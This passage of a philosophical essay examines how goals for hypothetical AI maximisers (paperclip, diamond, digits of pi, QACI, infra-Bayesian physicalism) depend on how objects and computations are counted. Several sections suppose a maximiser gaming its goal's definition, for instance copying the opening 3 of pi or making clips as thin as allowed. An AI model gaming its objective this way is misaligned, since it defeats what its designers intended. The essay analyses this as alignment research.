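The rules differ only in the value, h, that they give each half. Stock Q scores 9 + 4h, and it beats stock P when h is more than 0.25. Counting wholes sets h to 0, adding up amounts sets it to 0.5, and counting pieces sets it to 1. *When and why parts count* reports that children often count pieces, treating a broken piece of a fork as one fork.

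Stock Q scores higher under both the amount rule and the piece rule, but a machine would treat stock P differently depending on which rule it followed. If it cut all ten items in half, the score would rise from 10 to 20 under the piece rule, stay at 10 under the amount rule, and fall to zero under the rule that counts only wholes.

The theories don't agree on a score for stock Q either. Liebesman's function gives no count, because the four halves add up to 2 and it requires them to add up to less than 1. In Snyder and Barlew's measuring sense the answer is 11, but in their counting sense it is "nine, and four halves", which isn't a single number. If the items are novels, Haida and Trinh's measure gives 11 when the halves are both halves of two novels, and no number when they come from four different novels. Ordinary speakers don't need a single number, since they can say "nine, and four halves",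 but a utility function has to give each world one number, so whoever writes the goal must choose h.

### Object-seconds and the diamond maximiser

A measure goal is a goal whose value is an amount, such as a mass, that need not be a whole number. Some of the best-known thought experiments about AI use measure goals, though people usually describe the goal as making as many things as possible.

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser multiplies clips by the seconds each one lasts, so its unit is the clip-second, or more generally the object-second. One hundred clips that last ten seconds each are worth 1,000 clip-seconds, the same as a single clip that lasts 1,000 seconds. A machine that counted every clip that ever existed, regardless of how long it lasted, would value the hundred clips a hundred times as highly as the single clip.

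Object-seconds also avoid a problem that affects counts over a whole history. If N(t) is the number of clips that exist at time t, the total is:

**U(w) = ∫ N(t) dt**

This formula requires a count at each moment, but it doesn't require us to decide whether a clip today is the same clip as yesterday. Suppose a worker melts down a clip after an hour and immediately makes another from the metal, which also lasts an hour. We might argue about whether this is one clip or two, but the total is 7,200 clip-seconds either way, ignoring the moment of melting. Adding up regular stocktakes is a reasonable way to estimate clip-seconds, though it is misleading as a count of clips. The machine still needs a criterion for what one clip is at each moment, because N(t) is an ordinary count.

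The diamond maximiser goes further by dropping the count of everyday objects. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, poses the problem of specifying a program that would make about as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on a computer larger than physics allows. Arbital chose diamond because it seemed possible to define exactly. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and any number of neutrons, held together by the strong force. The utility of a whole history is the total "Minkowskian interval" that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. For each atom, this is the time that a clock travelling with it would record, so the total is the same for every observer.

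The score under this goal barely depends on the number of diamonds. A one-carat stone contains about 10²² carbon atoms. Splitting it in two lowers the score per second only because the atoms on the newly exposed surfaces no longer have four carbon neighbours, and those atoms make up well under a millionth of the total.

Even so, the definition isn't complete. Arbital leaves it to the reader to define "bound", and says that any crisp definition will do if we are confident that its maximum doesn't lie at something we wouldn't intuitively call diamond. That condition brings back the question of what counts as diamond. (Whether the goal would survive the discovery that carbon atoms are not what we thought is a separate problem.)

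### What a measure goal gains and what it still needs

A measure goal is attractive mainly because small changes in objects can make small changes in value. If someone scrapes a little metal off a clip whose wire has the minimum thickness in the American customs definition, the number of paperclips falls by one, but the mass of metal in the clip hardly changes. A clip of the maximum thickness uses about nine times as much metal as one of the same length at the minimum. A machine that maximises the number of clips therefore has a strong reason to make them as thin as the definition allows, but one that maximises their total mass doesn't.

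Measuring doesn't guarantee this smoothness, though. The total for "Maximise kilograms of paperclips" drops as suddenly as the count does, because a clip scraped below the limit stops contributing any of its mass. "Maximise kilograms of steel" has no such drop, but it isn't a goal about paperclips, since a solid block of steel scores as well as the same mass of clips. Liebesman's shares suggest a compromise, in which an object that narrowly fails to be a clip counts for slightly less than one. Someone would then have to specify the shares for every kind of near miss, including Petersen's flimsy clips and clips that nobody can use, which is more work than setting a single limit.

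The diamond maximiser's goal is smooth in a more limited way. Its units are tiny, so if one bond stretches past the limit for "bound", only the two atoms it joined drop out of the total. But if heat or pressure pushed every bond past the limit at once, the score per second would fall to zero, however small the change in each bond.

A measure goal needs a less demanding criterion of identity than a count does. We can find the mass of stock Q without deciding whether two halves make one item, as long as we don't weigh the same piece twice. Merging or splitting items doesn't change the total if the material stays the same. This removes one source of instability, but only from goals about material. A total in clip-seconds still depends on how many clips there are at each moment.

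Every measure goal still needs a criterion of application, which specifies what to measure, and a unit of amount. Switching from grams to ounces multiplies every value by the same number, so it doesn't change how the machine ranks its options, even when the outcomes are uncertain. The switch would matter only if the machine had to trade steel off against something else. But kilograms of wire, metres of wire and clip-seconds can each rank the same worlds in a different order. The dependence claim therefore holds for measuring as well as for counting.

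The unit must also stay the same from world to world. In Snyder and Barlew's measuring sense, the unit is an orange that the context makes salient, which works well when everyone is looking at the same fruit bowl. Suppose a goal measures orange in units of each world's typical orange. A world with 100 kilograms of orange then scores 500 if its typical orange weighs 200 grams, and 1,000 if it weighs 100 grams. The machine could double its score by breeding oranges half the weight, without producing any more orange. With a reference orange fixed at 200 grams, both worlds score 500.

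## The view that the world supplies the units

Realists about units think the world already contains the best units, such as horses, stars and atoms, and that people who count them have found these units rather than invented them. The reference orange is different, because whoever fixes it at 200 grams could just as well fix it at 210. Realists can accept the dependence claim, that every count needs a concept, but they deny that one concept is as good as another. They expect the good concepts to stay the same as we learn more.

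### Wiggins's fishing net

Wiggins, in *Sameness and Substance Renewed* (2001), describes singling something out as dividing up reality "in such a way as to discover x there". He thinks we need concepts to pick out a horse as one thing, but he denies that our concepts make the horse. He compares them to a fishing net, whose mesh determines "not what fish are in the sea, but which ones we shall catch". Ferner (2014), in a thesis on Wiggins, quotes the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski as an example of the view that Wiggins rejects. Kołakowski thought that we divide the world to suit our practical needs, and that we could in principle have had objects such as "half a horse and a piece of river".

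Wiggins allows us some freedom over which concepts we use. *The Social Constructivist Debate* (2007), a blog essay on his work by Man Without Qualities, explains that our interests lead us to one set of concepts or another, but after that nothing we do determines whether a particular thing satisfies them.

For some concepts, the world even helps to complete the definition. Wiggins calls a definition "real" if it has to refer to actual specimens. A water-vole, for example, is anything relevantly similar to *that* animal, and the animal's nature, whatever it turns out to be, helps to determine which similarities are relevant. People pointed at gold long before chemists found that its atoms have 79 protons. This is a good answer to Petersen's worry about samples, because a machine given a sample of gold can find out which similarities matter by studying it.

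Wiggins's main argument is that people agree remarkably often about whether a thing has survived some change, and that the best explanation is that they grasp what kind of thing it is. A reviewer of his *Sameness and Substance Renewed* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews prefers the philosopher David Lewis's explanation, which is that a vast number of overlapping objects persist through time, and our shared interests lead us to talk about the same few. This explains why we agree about cows and pigs but disagree about software, companies and football teams that move to another city. The reviewer's point seems right, so agreement alone is weak evidence for realism. A unit that survives a change of theory is better evidence, because people still agree on it when their beliefs differ.

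Wiggins himself didn't think knowing what makes this F the same as that one is always enough to count Fs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, besides the Pope's crown, he listed waves, worms, gardens, crystals and pieces of string as things we can single out but can't always count.

### Atoms and elements

Chemistry provides the realist's best historical case. In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, Perrin (1926) began with the observation that water looks "perfectly homogeneous and continuous", as though we could add or remove as little as we liked. If water really were continuous, we could measure it, but there would be nothing in it to count. Perrin had helped to settle the question by showing that 13 ways of calculating how many molecules a standard amount of a substance contains gave similar answers.

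By then, chemists had been reasoning about numbers of atoms for a century, often wrongly. John Dalton, who revived atomism in the early 1800s, assumed that if only one compound of two elements was known, it contained their atoms in equal numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Chemistry*, he therefore took water to have one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom, when it has two. He also believed that atoms of the same element weigh the same, and that each atom has an atmosphere of caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. Dalton was wrong about the number of hydrogen atoms only if, despite these false beliefs, he was talking about the same atoms as we are. Wiggins would say that chemists have changed their conception of an atom but kept the concept, as people did with frogs when they learned that tadpoles turn into them.

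The discovery of isotopes was a harder test for this view. In 1913 Frederick Soddy showed that atoms with different weights can occupy the same place in the periodic table. This didn't change the number of atoms in a lump of lead, but it put the number of elements in doubt, because chemists had used atomic weight to tell elements apart. In 1916 the chemist Friedrich Paneth pointed out that this criterion led to an absurd result. Mixing lead of atomic weight 207.2 with lead of atomic weight 206.0 might produce lead of weight 206.6, which would count as a third element. A machine that maximised the number of elements by this criterion could have kept raising its score by mixing lead in new proportions.

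In 1923, delegates to the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) ruled that an element's place in the periodic table depends on its atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus. Philosophers disagree about whether they were recognising a fact or making a choice. Brad Wray calls the change a scientific revolution, because "chemical element" came to apply to a significantly different set of things. Scerri (2022), in *A new response to Wray and an attempt to widen the conversation*, replies that chemists had merely narrowed their attention from the whole atom to the proton. He contrasts elements, which he regards as natural kinds, with planets, whose number fell when astronomers voted to exclude Pluto. But Paul Needham argues that isotopes are different substances because they behave differently in reactions. For example, water made with heavy hydrogen is poisonous.

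Scerri has the better of the argument about whether this was a revolution, but Needham's objection shows that chemists could have drawn finer distinctions and still been following nature. The history therefore supports realism more strongly for the number of atoms than for the number of elements. (Whether a goal about carbon atoms should include carbon-14, and how a machine should carry such a goal over to a theory of nuclei, are separate questions.)

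### The mole

Chemists count atoms by the mole. Until 2019, a mole was as many entities as there are atoms in 0.012 kilograms of carbon-12 (Dodd, 2011, *Unit of amount of substance (mole)*). Since 20 May 2019, the official definition published by IUPAC has set it at exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³ elementary entities. The definition also requires someone to specify the entities, which may be atoms, molecules, ions, electrons, other particles or a "specified group of particles".

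Defining the mole as a fixed number supports the realist's view, because a number can serve as a unit for every chemical substance only if those substances come in countable pieces. If water were as continuous as it looks, "6.02214076 × 10²³ of water" would have no meaning. The size of the number doesn't support the realist's view, since a committee chose it, as somebody once chose twelve for a dozen.

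The requirement to specify the entity supports Frege. A mole of water molecules contains three moles of atoms and ten moles of electrons, or half a mole of pairs if the specified entity is a pair of molecules. The realist can reply that molecules, atoms and electrons are all units that scientists discovered, and that we only choose which of them to count. Pairs are harder to explain this way because any two molecules make a pair, yet the definition allows them.

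### Natural latents

If the world supplies good units, agents with different theories should be able to find the same ones. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when this must happen. The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as a doctor uses an infection to explain both a fever and a rash.

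A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

**Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

**Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that the two observations are independent once we know Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either observation alone. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. We can estimate the temperature from any reasonably large region of the gas. Once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the detailed motion of the molecules in one region by looking at the molecules in another region far away.

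The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part holds because anything we can learn from each observation alone is something the two share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's. For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since nothing further in X₁ could depend on X₂ once he knows all of X₁. He could equally use X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, we must be able to work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means.

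The conditions don't have to hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side in the first batch almost satisfies redundancy, because someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority side.

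Natural latents could explain how a unit survives a scientific revolution. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains everything that connects those parts, then the old theory's natural latents must be functions of the variables in the new one. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that many sets of observations have no natural latent.

### Balls and clouds

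This example, which isn't from their paper, applies the conditions to a number. Someone photographs the inside of a box of identical balls, shakes the box thoroughly and photographs it again. Every ball is visible in both photographs, so we can get the number of balls from either one, and the number satisfies redundancy. Once we know there are seven balls, knowing their positions in the first photograph doesn't help us predict their positions in the second, so the number also satisfies mediation. Bob might think in terms of patches of colour and have no word for "ball", but if he predicts the photographs as well as Alice does and can explain what the two photographs have in common, his variables must determine the number of balls.

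Without the shaking, the photographs would also share the positions of the balls, so the number would not account for everything they have in common and would not be a natural latent. It would still be a function of any latent that Bob could use, because the "if" part of the theorem needs only redundancy from Alice's variable.

Suppose two people photograph the same sky a minute apart. If it contains three small clouds far from each other, both photographs will show three. But if the sky is full of ragged cloud, thin wisps might connect some of the masses in one photograph and not in the other, so that the same rule gives seven clouds in the first and nine in the second. The number of clouds then fails redundancy. The proportion of the sky covered by cloud might hardly differ between the photographs, so a measure could pass the test when a count fails.

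Even for balls, the theorem doesn't supply the unit the realist needs. If the number of balls, N, is a natural latent, so is 2ᴺ − 1, the number of combinations of balls, because we can work out either number from the other. The two numbers are equivalent under the theorem, but an agent counting combinations will take gambles that an agent counting balls will refuse, as with the five wires. Alice can be sure that Bob's model contains the information she needs, but she still has to tell him which number to maximise.

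The tolerance for error is also an average over the situations that Alice and Bob expect. A machine with a goal may create situations that they thought very unlikely, such as a box full of half-melted balls, and these hardly affect the average. (How far people and trained models do pick out the same units is a question for experiments.)

### Borderline members

A concept can be easy to translate and still have borderline members. If Alice and Bob have exactly the same concept of a mountain, they will hesitate over the same hills. One realist reply is that uncertainty about a thing's edges need not affect the count. Wiggins holds that it can be definite which mountain we mean even if it is indefinite how far the mountain extends. Three peaks with vague foothills would then still be three mountains. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this hard to reconcile with Wiggins's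 claim that knowing what kind of thing something is settles how long it lasts, and asks why a mountain's limits should be definite in time but not in space. That is a problem for Wiggins's wider theory, but it doesn't affect the count. More seriously, the reply doesn't help when it is unclear whether a ridge with two summits is one mountain or two.

The realist's best reply is that some natural kinds have gaps between them. Every nucleus has a whole number of protons, so nothing is halfway between gold, with 79, and mercury, with 80. The realist can then treat borderline mountains as a reason to choose better concepts, some of which are found in nature. This reply is persuasive for chemical elements, but there may be few such kinds among larger things. Ferner notes that philosophers of biology disagree about what makes something a single organism. Everyday ways of picking out organisms work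 fairly well for the higher vertebrates but fail for fungi and slime moulds.

### Things made for a purpose

Artefacts are a bigger problem, because the best-known counting goal is to make paperclips, which are artefacts. Wiggins thinks people group artefacts by what they are for, using descriptions that are "indifferent to specific constitution". Clocks can run on springs, weights or batteries, so nobody could find out what a clock is by analysing the material of a sample, as chemists did with gold. Wiggins's example of a definition that needs no specimens is Aristotle's account of a house as a shelter against destruction by wind, rain and heat. "Paperclip" seems much more like "house" than "gold", which again raises Petersen's question about which similarities matter.

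The realist's best reply is that purposes are part of the world too. People decided they wanted something to hold papers together, but they don't decide whether a given piece of bent wire can do so. On Ferner's reading, Wiggins takes artefacts to be different from natural things but just as real. This reply works as long as the purpose stays fixed. But whether something serves a purpose often depends on other objects and on people, as the reviewer points out about the brightness control on a computer. If a paperclip must be of some use to someone, a machine could change the number of paperclips without bending any wire, by changing what people want.

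A realist might also appeal to natural latents. If one factory machine makes every clip in a box, we can work out the design from any single clip, so the design could be a natural latent for the whole box. But Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent contains everything we can learn from each observation separately. For the clips, this includes the alloy and the length as well as the double loop. A machine therefore can't use the design to determine whether a clip 20 nanometres long, or one made of a different metal, is still a paperclip.

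## The view that a goal stated in pure mathematics needs no units

If nature doesn't supply a unit for things like paperclips, someone writing a goal could try to leave out physical things and state it entirely in mathematics. Orthogonal, a research group that works on how to give advanced AI systems safe goals, recommends this. It argues that an AI's concepts will break and take new shapes as it learns, which is called ontology change. If a developer builds a goal around the part of an AI's model that represents diamonds or human welfare, the goal may not survive this change or carry over to the next AI that the first one builds. Orthogonal therefore wants a goal made entirely of formal mathematics, with no human words for the AI to interpret. An imaginary computer with unlimited power should act well if given this goal, and a real AI would act on its best guesses about what the mathematics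 implies.

One commenter replied that an AI's understanding of mathematics could shift too, since even people disagree about its foundations. This objection is weak for goals about ordinary arithmetic, because the rival foundations all give pi the same digits. A more serious problem is that a goal can mention pi and still be about physical things.

### Computing digits of pi

One of Bostrom's examples of a simple goal was calculating digits of pi for ever. Mathematics determines the digits, and no discovery in physics could change them. But a machine computing a digit is a physical event, so the goal of computing as many digits as possible requires counting such events.

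Suppose one computer stores the first 1,000 digits of pi and another stores the first 600. The number of digits they have computed depends on what counts as one digit:

| One digit is | Count | Easiest way to raise the count |
|---|---|---|
| A stored numeral | 1,600 | Copy the opening 3 |
| A position in pi | 1,000 | Work out the next position |
| A kind of numeral, from 0 to 9 | 10 | None |

A machine counting digits of pi could copy the opening 3 forever if it counted every stored numeral. If it counted only different numerals, it would finish after 33 digits, when 0 becomes the last of the ten to appear. Most people probably mean positions in the expansion, but the number of positions depends on the notation. The first 1,000 decimal digits specify pi about as precisely as 3,320 binary digits do, so the machine could more than triple its score by switching to binary.

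The criterion of application, which determines what counts as a computed digit, is also unclear. A printer that types numerals at random will put the right one in any given place a tenth of the time. The goal needs a rule for telling a computation of pi from a lucky guess. Without one, the printer's correct numerals would count as computed digits, and a roomful of such printers might beat a good computer.

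### A question that nobody asks

Orthogonal's own proposal for a formal goal is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, presents it as a conversation between characters from an anime series. The idea is to define, in mathematics, what a particular person would have answered to a question that nobody actually asks them. It works like this:

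1. Before launching the AI, someone generates a random file of several gigabytes and reads it straight away.
2. If the file turned out to contain a question, they would spend about a week on it and save their answer as a second file. In reality the file is noise, so they carry on and launch the AI.
3. The AI's goal is a formula that covers every universe a computer program could generate. It picks out those that contain the random file, and swaps the file for a question of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions.
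4. The formula then runs each altered universe forward until the answer file appears.
5. The answer can be a piece of mathematics that includes a further question to the same person. They can therefore pass notes from one imaginary week to the next, and many versions of them can check each other's work in case one gets hit by a truck.
6. The final answer is a function that gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1. The AI outputs a single action, such as a computer command, that it expects to score well.

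Nobody could carry out this calculation. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a defence of the plan, argues that nobody has to, because a capable AI can work out what the formula leads to without running it. Leake makes a similar point about people, who can guess what a friend is thinking without computing the history of the universe.

QACI isn't a counting goal, since it scores actions rather than worlds. If the person answering wanted as much diamond as possible, they would still have to decide what counts as diamond, but they would have those imaginary weeks to think about it.

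### Finding a file in physics

Individuation returns at the third step, because particles don't come labelled 0 and 1. Leake and Persson, who wrote the plan out in full as mathematics, use a pair of programs to find the file. One program, f, takes the complete state of a world, ω, and separates it into the file, b, and everything else, τ. The other program, g, builds a world from the same remainder and a replacement file, b′. The pair must satisfy two conditions:

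**f(ω) = (b, τ)**

**f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ)**

The first means that f finds the original file, and the second means that f finds the replacement once g has put it in. Many pairs of programs will pass, so the formula gives each pair a weight. A pair gets more weight if its programs are simple and fast, and if the altered world shares more of its past with the original. Among the world-states where a pair works, the formula uses only the closest in time.

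Leake's toy universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Suppose a row of eight cells reads live, live, dead, live, dead, dead, live, dead. The row contains the file 11010010 if live means 1, 00101101 if live means 0, and 01001011 if live means 1 and we read from right to left. Even under a single reading, a given eight-bit file turns up by chance about four million times in a billion random bits. A random one-gigabyte file has eight billion bits, so the chance that it appears at any given place by accident is one in 2 to the power of eight billion.

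This is the basis of Orthogonal's reply to a reader who wanted the approach tried on an easier problem, such as maximising diamond. Orthogonal thinks diamond is harder, because we would have to specify it in terms of physics in a way that survives a change of ontology, whereas a long random file is pure information and should depend less on the physics. Orthogonal is right about accidental matches. QACI also has the advantage that the question and answer come before the AI's launch, so the AI can't change them. A diamond maximiser will make whatever meets the definition with the fewest resources, so its definition has to hold up in worlds the machine builds.

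Copies are more difficult, because a computer may hold the same file on its disk and in its memory, and show it on its screen. If the formula swaps the copy on the disk after the computer has loaded the file, the person sees noise instead of the question. *QACI the problem of blob location causality* proposes a list of weighted guesses, such as a 40% chance that the file is here and a 25% chance that it is there, so that nobody has to decide which copy is the real one. It also warns that an AI, or distant aliens, could fill the future with fake questions and answers that are easy to find, so it suggests looking only at intervals before "the first instance of the AI". But that phrase needs its own criterion of identity. If a technician launches the program, it crashes, and the technician relaunches it, we have to decide whether the first launch was an instance of the AI.

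Leake and Persson avoid the phrase by using another file, created after the question but before the launch, and requiring that file to lie in the question's future. They also add to each answer a long code meant to be hard to forge. These measures make mistakes less likely, but the formula then has more data to locate.

Critics doubted that any file could be unique enough. One argued that in a large enough multiverse, someone produces every possible file and aliens somewhere fake the whole scene. Another asked whether the "what if" in the plan was well defined. QACI's author replied that the formula might pick out the wrong thing but would not be under-defined. That is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, but it doesn't ensure that the formula picks out the right file. *The formal goal is a pointer* accepts that if the formula misses its target, the AI will maximise something else.

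The weights also depend on choices that aren't mathematically required. How simple a program is depends on the language it's written in. Leake also has to decide how much each step in a universe's history matters, and makes the weight fall with the square of the number of steps. When one character asks why, another answers that at some point you just have to pick something. QACI doesn't define "one file", but its weights serve the same purpose. Different weights could favour a different action, so the dependence claim applies to QACI too.

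### Counting computations instead of objects

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that lets an agent's goal refer to the physical world without naming physical objects. Goals in this theory are about computations. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

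Each hypothesis in the theory describes a physical universe together with the outputs of computer programs. The hypotheses share a list of programs but no list of objects to count, since one might describe the universe in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that the universe runs a program if the universe would look different if the program's output were different.

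Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, the agent has no idea which, and only a lamp could depend on the output. If the lamp is always off for 0 and always on for 1, the universe certainly runs the program. A faulty lamp might be on 10% of the time for 0 and 70% of the time for 1. Whatever the output, this lamp is on at least 10% of the time and off at least 30% of the time, so the two patterns overlap by 40%. The probability that the universe runs the program is therefore at least 60%.

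The agent's loss, the number it tries to keep low, depends only on which programs run and what they output. Kosoy tells Filan that a paperclip maximiser of this kind would need a model of physics in which someone can define a paperclip. Its goal would then be for the universe to run simulations of this model that contain many paperclips. Petersen's question about clips in a simulated world therefore has an answer under this theory: they count, because the theory does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it.

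Stating a goal in pure mathematics protects it from discoveries about what our universe is made of, since the goal doesn't refer to our universe's particles. But someone still has to choose a mathematical model and define one paperclip inside it. Kosoy and Appel accept this in the case of diamond, where a definition by chemical properties and one by molecular structure might agree in our universe but disagree in others. They regard the choice between the two as simply a matter of definition.

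Kosoy makes a more radical claim about copies, that the number of exact copies isn't well defined. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine an AI running on two servers in different rooms, which looks like two copies. If we move the servers into the same room, there still seem to be two. But a single computer could also calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, or have thicker wires, and it's unclear where two copies become one. In the theory, the universe either runs a program on a given input or it doesn't. Running it on two different inputs, such as the sight of a red room and the sight of a green one, does make a difference.

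For a counting goal, this means that a simulated desk with ten paperclips scores ten, not 10,000, when the same simulation is run a thousand times. Two identical boxes of clips within one simulated shop can still count separately, because they are in different places in the same history. Counts from different histories aren't added together either. In Kosoy and Appel's constructions for such goals, the loss comes from the best history the universe runs. If one simulated desk has ten clips and another has seven, the score is ten, so a maximiser should try to fit all its paperclips into a single history. The rule is clear, but it isn't what people ordinarily mean by making as many paperclips as possible.

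The theory also restricts which goals an agent can have. A more detailed description of the universe might always reveal further programs, so the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running. Since it plans for the worst case, it can't usefully prefer that a program not run. The resulting rule is that running more programs can never make things worse, which Kosoy calls the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. The rule allows a paperclip maximiser but excludes the goal of having as few running simulations of paperclips as possible. Kosoy and Appel have since added a note that there seem to be ways around it.

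### When two programs are the same computation

If exact copies count once, we need to know what makes two running programs copies. A sceptic who discussed the theory with Kosoy wondered whether people start running a different algorithm when they drink alcohol.

Computer scientists have the same difficulty with much simpler programs. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) uses the example of sorting a list. Mergesort and quicksort are different methods that produce the same sorted list, and programmers can write each of them in many slightly different ways. Suppose a disk holds two differently written versions of mergesort, one version of quicksort, and an exact copy of that version:

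| Two files hold the same computation if they | Number of computations |
|---|---|
| Give the same output for every input | 1 |
| Use the same method | 2 |
| Have identical code | 3 |
| Are the same file | 4 |

*When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) finds that comparing outputs is too coarse a test, because it would treat a fast method for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points as the same algorithm as trying every possible network. Requiring identical code is too strict for most purposes. Under that requirement, a machine that maximised the number of different computations could raise its score by renaming a variable.

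"Uses the same method" is closest to what people usually mean, but it is also the hardest test to make exact. The 2017 book describes the judgment as partly subjective and notes that each answer yields a different collection of algorithms. A 2008 paper, also called *When are two algorithms the same?*, argues that no suitable equivalence relation exists. One reason for doubt is that a long enough series of edits could turn mergesort into quicksort, even though each edit might seem to leave the method unchanged. "Same method" would then not divide programs into the separate groups that a count requires.

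The 2025 paper proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no answer. As with replacing a count with a measure, we can't tell from a distance how many methods are on the disk. Treating programs less than 1 unit apart as the same doesn't produce separate groups either, because programs x and y might be 0.6 apart, and y and z 0.6 apart, but x and z 1.2 apart.

Kosoy and Appel's theory is closest to the first row of the table, because it is based on outputs. If a hypothesis assumes that two programs always agree, anything in the universe that reveals one program's output also reveals the other's, so a universe that runs either counts as running both. But an agent may not know that two programs agree. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* points out that no general procedure can determine whether two programs compute the same function, although the question always has an answer.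 Which computations the universe runs seems to depend on what a hypothesis assumes, so Kosoy and Appel also ask whether it is an objective fact. They suggest that it may be, but leave the question open. If it isn't, an agent's unit could change as it learns more mathematics, even if its physics stays the same, which would support the instability claim.

### Goals without physical units

Some counts need no physical units. There are 25 prime numbers below 100, and that doesn't depend on any physical fact. But Frege's point about concepts applies in mathematics too. The equation x² − 2x + 1 = 0 has one root, or two if we count a repeated root twice. Someone has to choose which way to count, and the answer is then the same in every possible world.

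For the same reason, these counts can't serve as utility functions over worlds. If U(w) is the number of primes below 100, every world scores 25 and the agent has no reason to do anything. A goal can guide action only if its value varies with something the agent can choose.

The agent could choose between strings of symbols, with a goal that scores each string by how many correct digits of pi it starts with, so that 3.1415 scores 5 and 3.1416 scores 4. If the length is limited, there is a best string, and adding copies of the opening 3 doesn't raise the score. The score also doesn't depend on how many places the string is stored in or what it is stored on. A machine can use goals like this to choose its output, as any calculator does.

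QACI's last step has this form, because the AI chooses a string that the formula scores highly. Leake stresses that nobody tells the AI the formula describes its own world. Engineers still have to decide which physical event counts as the output and seal the AI off so that it can't affect the world in other ways, but neither task is part of the goal. The formula itself still depends on physical individuation, because it has to locate particular files in the world before its scores can usefully guide action there.

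The string version of the pi goal avoids this only because it isn't about the world. Whether a machine achieves that goal doesn't depend on whether anyone stores its answer or whether there are more digits in the world tomorrow. The goal of Bostrom's machine, which goes on calculating for ever, does depend on what happens tomorrow, so it needs a rule for what counts as computing one more digit.

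## Whether vague or overlapping objects have a definite count

Most things that people want more of have vague boundaries, and the words for them have vague meanings. These two kinds of vagueness affect a counting goal differently. Sometimes it is unclear whether something is a paperclip at all, such as a bent wire that can barely hold two sheets of paper together. Even when there is clearly a paperclip on the desk, it can be unclear which of the atoms on its surface belong to it, so many slightly different objects are equally good candidates for being that paperclip.

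Blurred meanings produce the old puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing them all does. Blurred edges cause a different problem, which arises even for a typical cloud or clip. The philosopher Peter Unger drew attention to this problem in 1980 and later wrote in *The Mental Problems of the Many* that his key ideas had little to do with arguments about heaps.

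### The problem of the many

A cloud is a swarm of water droplets that thins out gradually at the edge. Suppose we see one cloud in the sky, and ten droplets near its edge are neither clearly part of it nor clearly outside it. The cloud's core together with any selection of those ten makes an object that looks like a cloud and can rain like one. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such objects, and none is a better candidate for being the cloud than the others. If they all count as clouds, there are 1,024 clouds where we see one, and if having equally good alternatives rules them all out, there are none.

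Unger called this the problem of the many. In the same year, Peter Geach published a similar puzzle about a cat called Tibbles, who has 1,000 hairs. If someone plucked out one hair, what remained would clearly be a cat. Geach argued that plucking a hair can't create a cat, so all of Tibbles except that hair must have been a cat already. The same is true for each of the other hairs, which makes 1,000 cats, and Tibbles with every hair in place makes 1,001.

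In *Many, but almost one*, Lewis (1999) rejects this argument because plucking the hair may turn what was part of a cat into the whole of that cat. But he thinks the puzzle returns when Tibbles sheds in spring. Each hair loosens gradually and passes through a stage when it is neither definitely part of the cat nor definitely not. If all 1,000 hairs are at that stage at once, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates for being the cat.

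When a paperclip rusts, it can be unclear whether some loose atoms are still part of it. Each way of including or excluding those atoms gives a different candidate for the clip, so each additional doubtful atom doubles the number of candidates. If every clip has ten doubtful atoms, 1,000 clips contain 1,024,000 candidates. A single clip with 20 contains 1,048,576, so a machine that counted every candidate would get a higher count by slightly corroding one clip than by making a thousand. Anyone who wants paperclips therefore needs a rule that counts one clip where we see one.

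### Getting back to one

Unger concluded that there are no clouds, because he thought the concept of a cloud rests on inconsistent assumptions. If he was right, a goal of making clouds or paperclips has a value of zero in every world, as it would under compositional nihilism. A few philosophers instead accept all the candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* points out that a room that seems to contain one person would then contain millions, who all raise their arms at the same moment. Most philosophers want to keep the count at one. Different proposals do this by adjusting the criterion of application, the criterion of identity or the domain.

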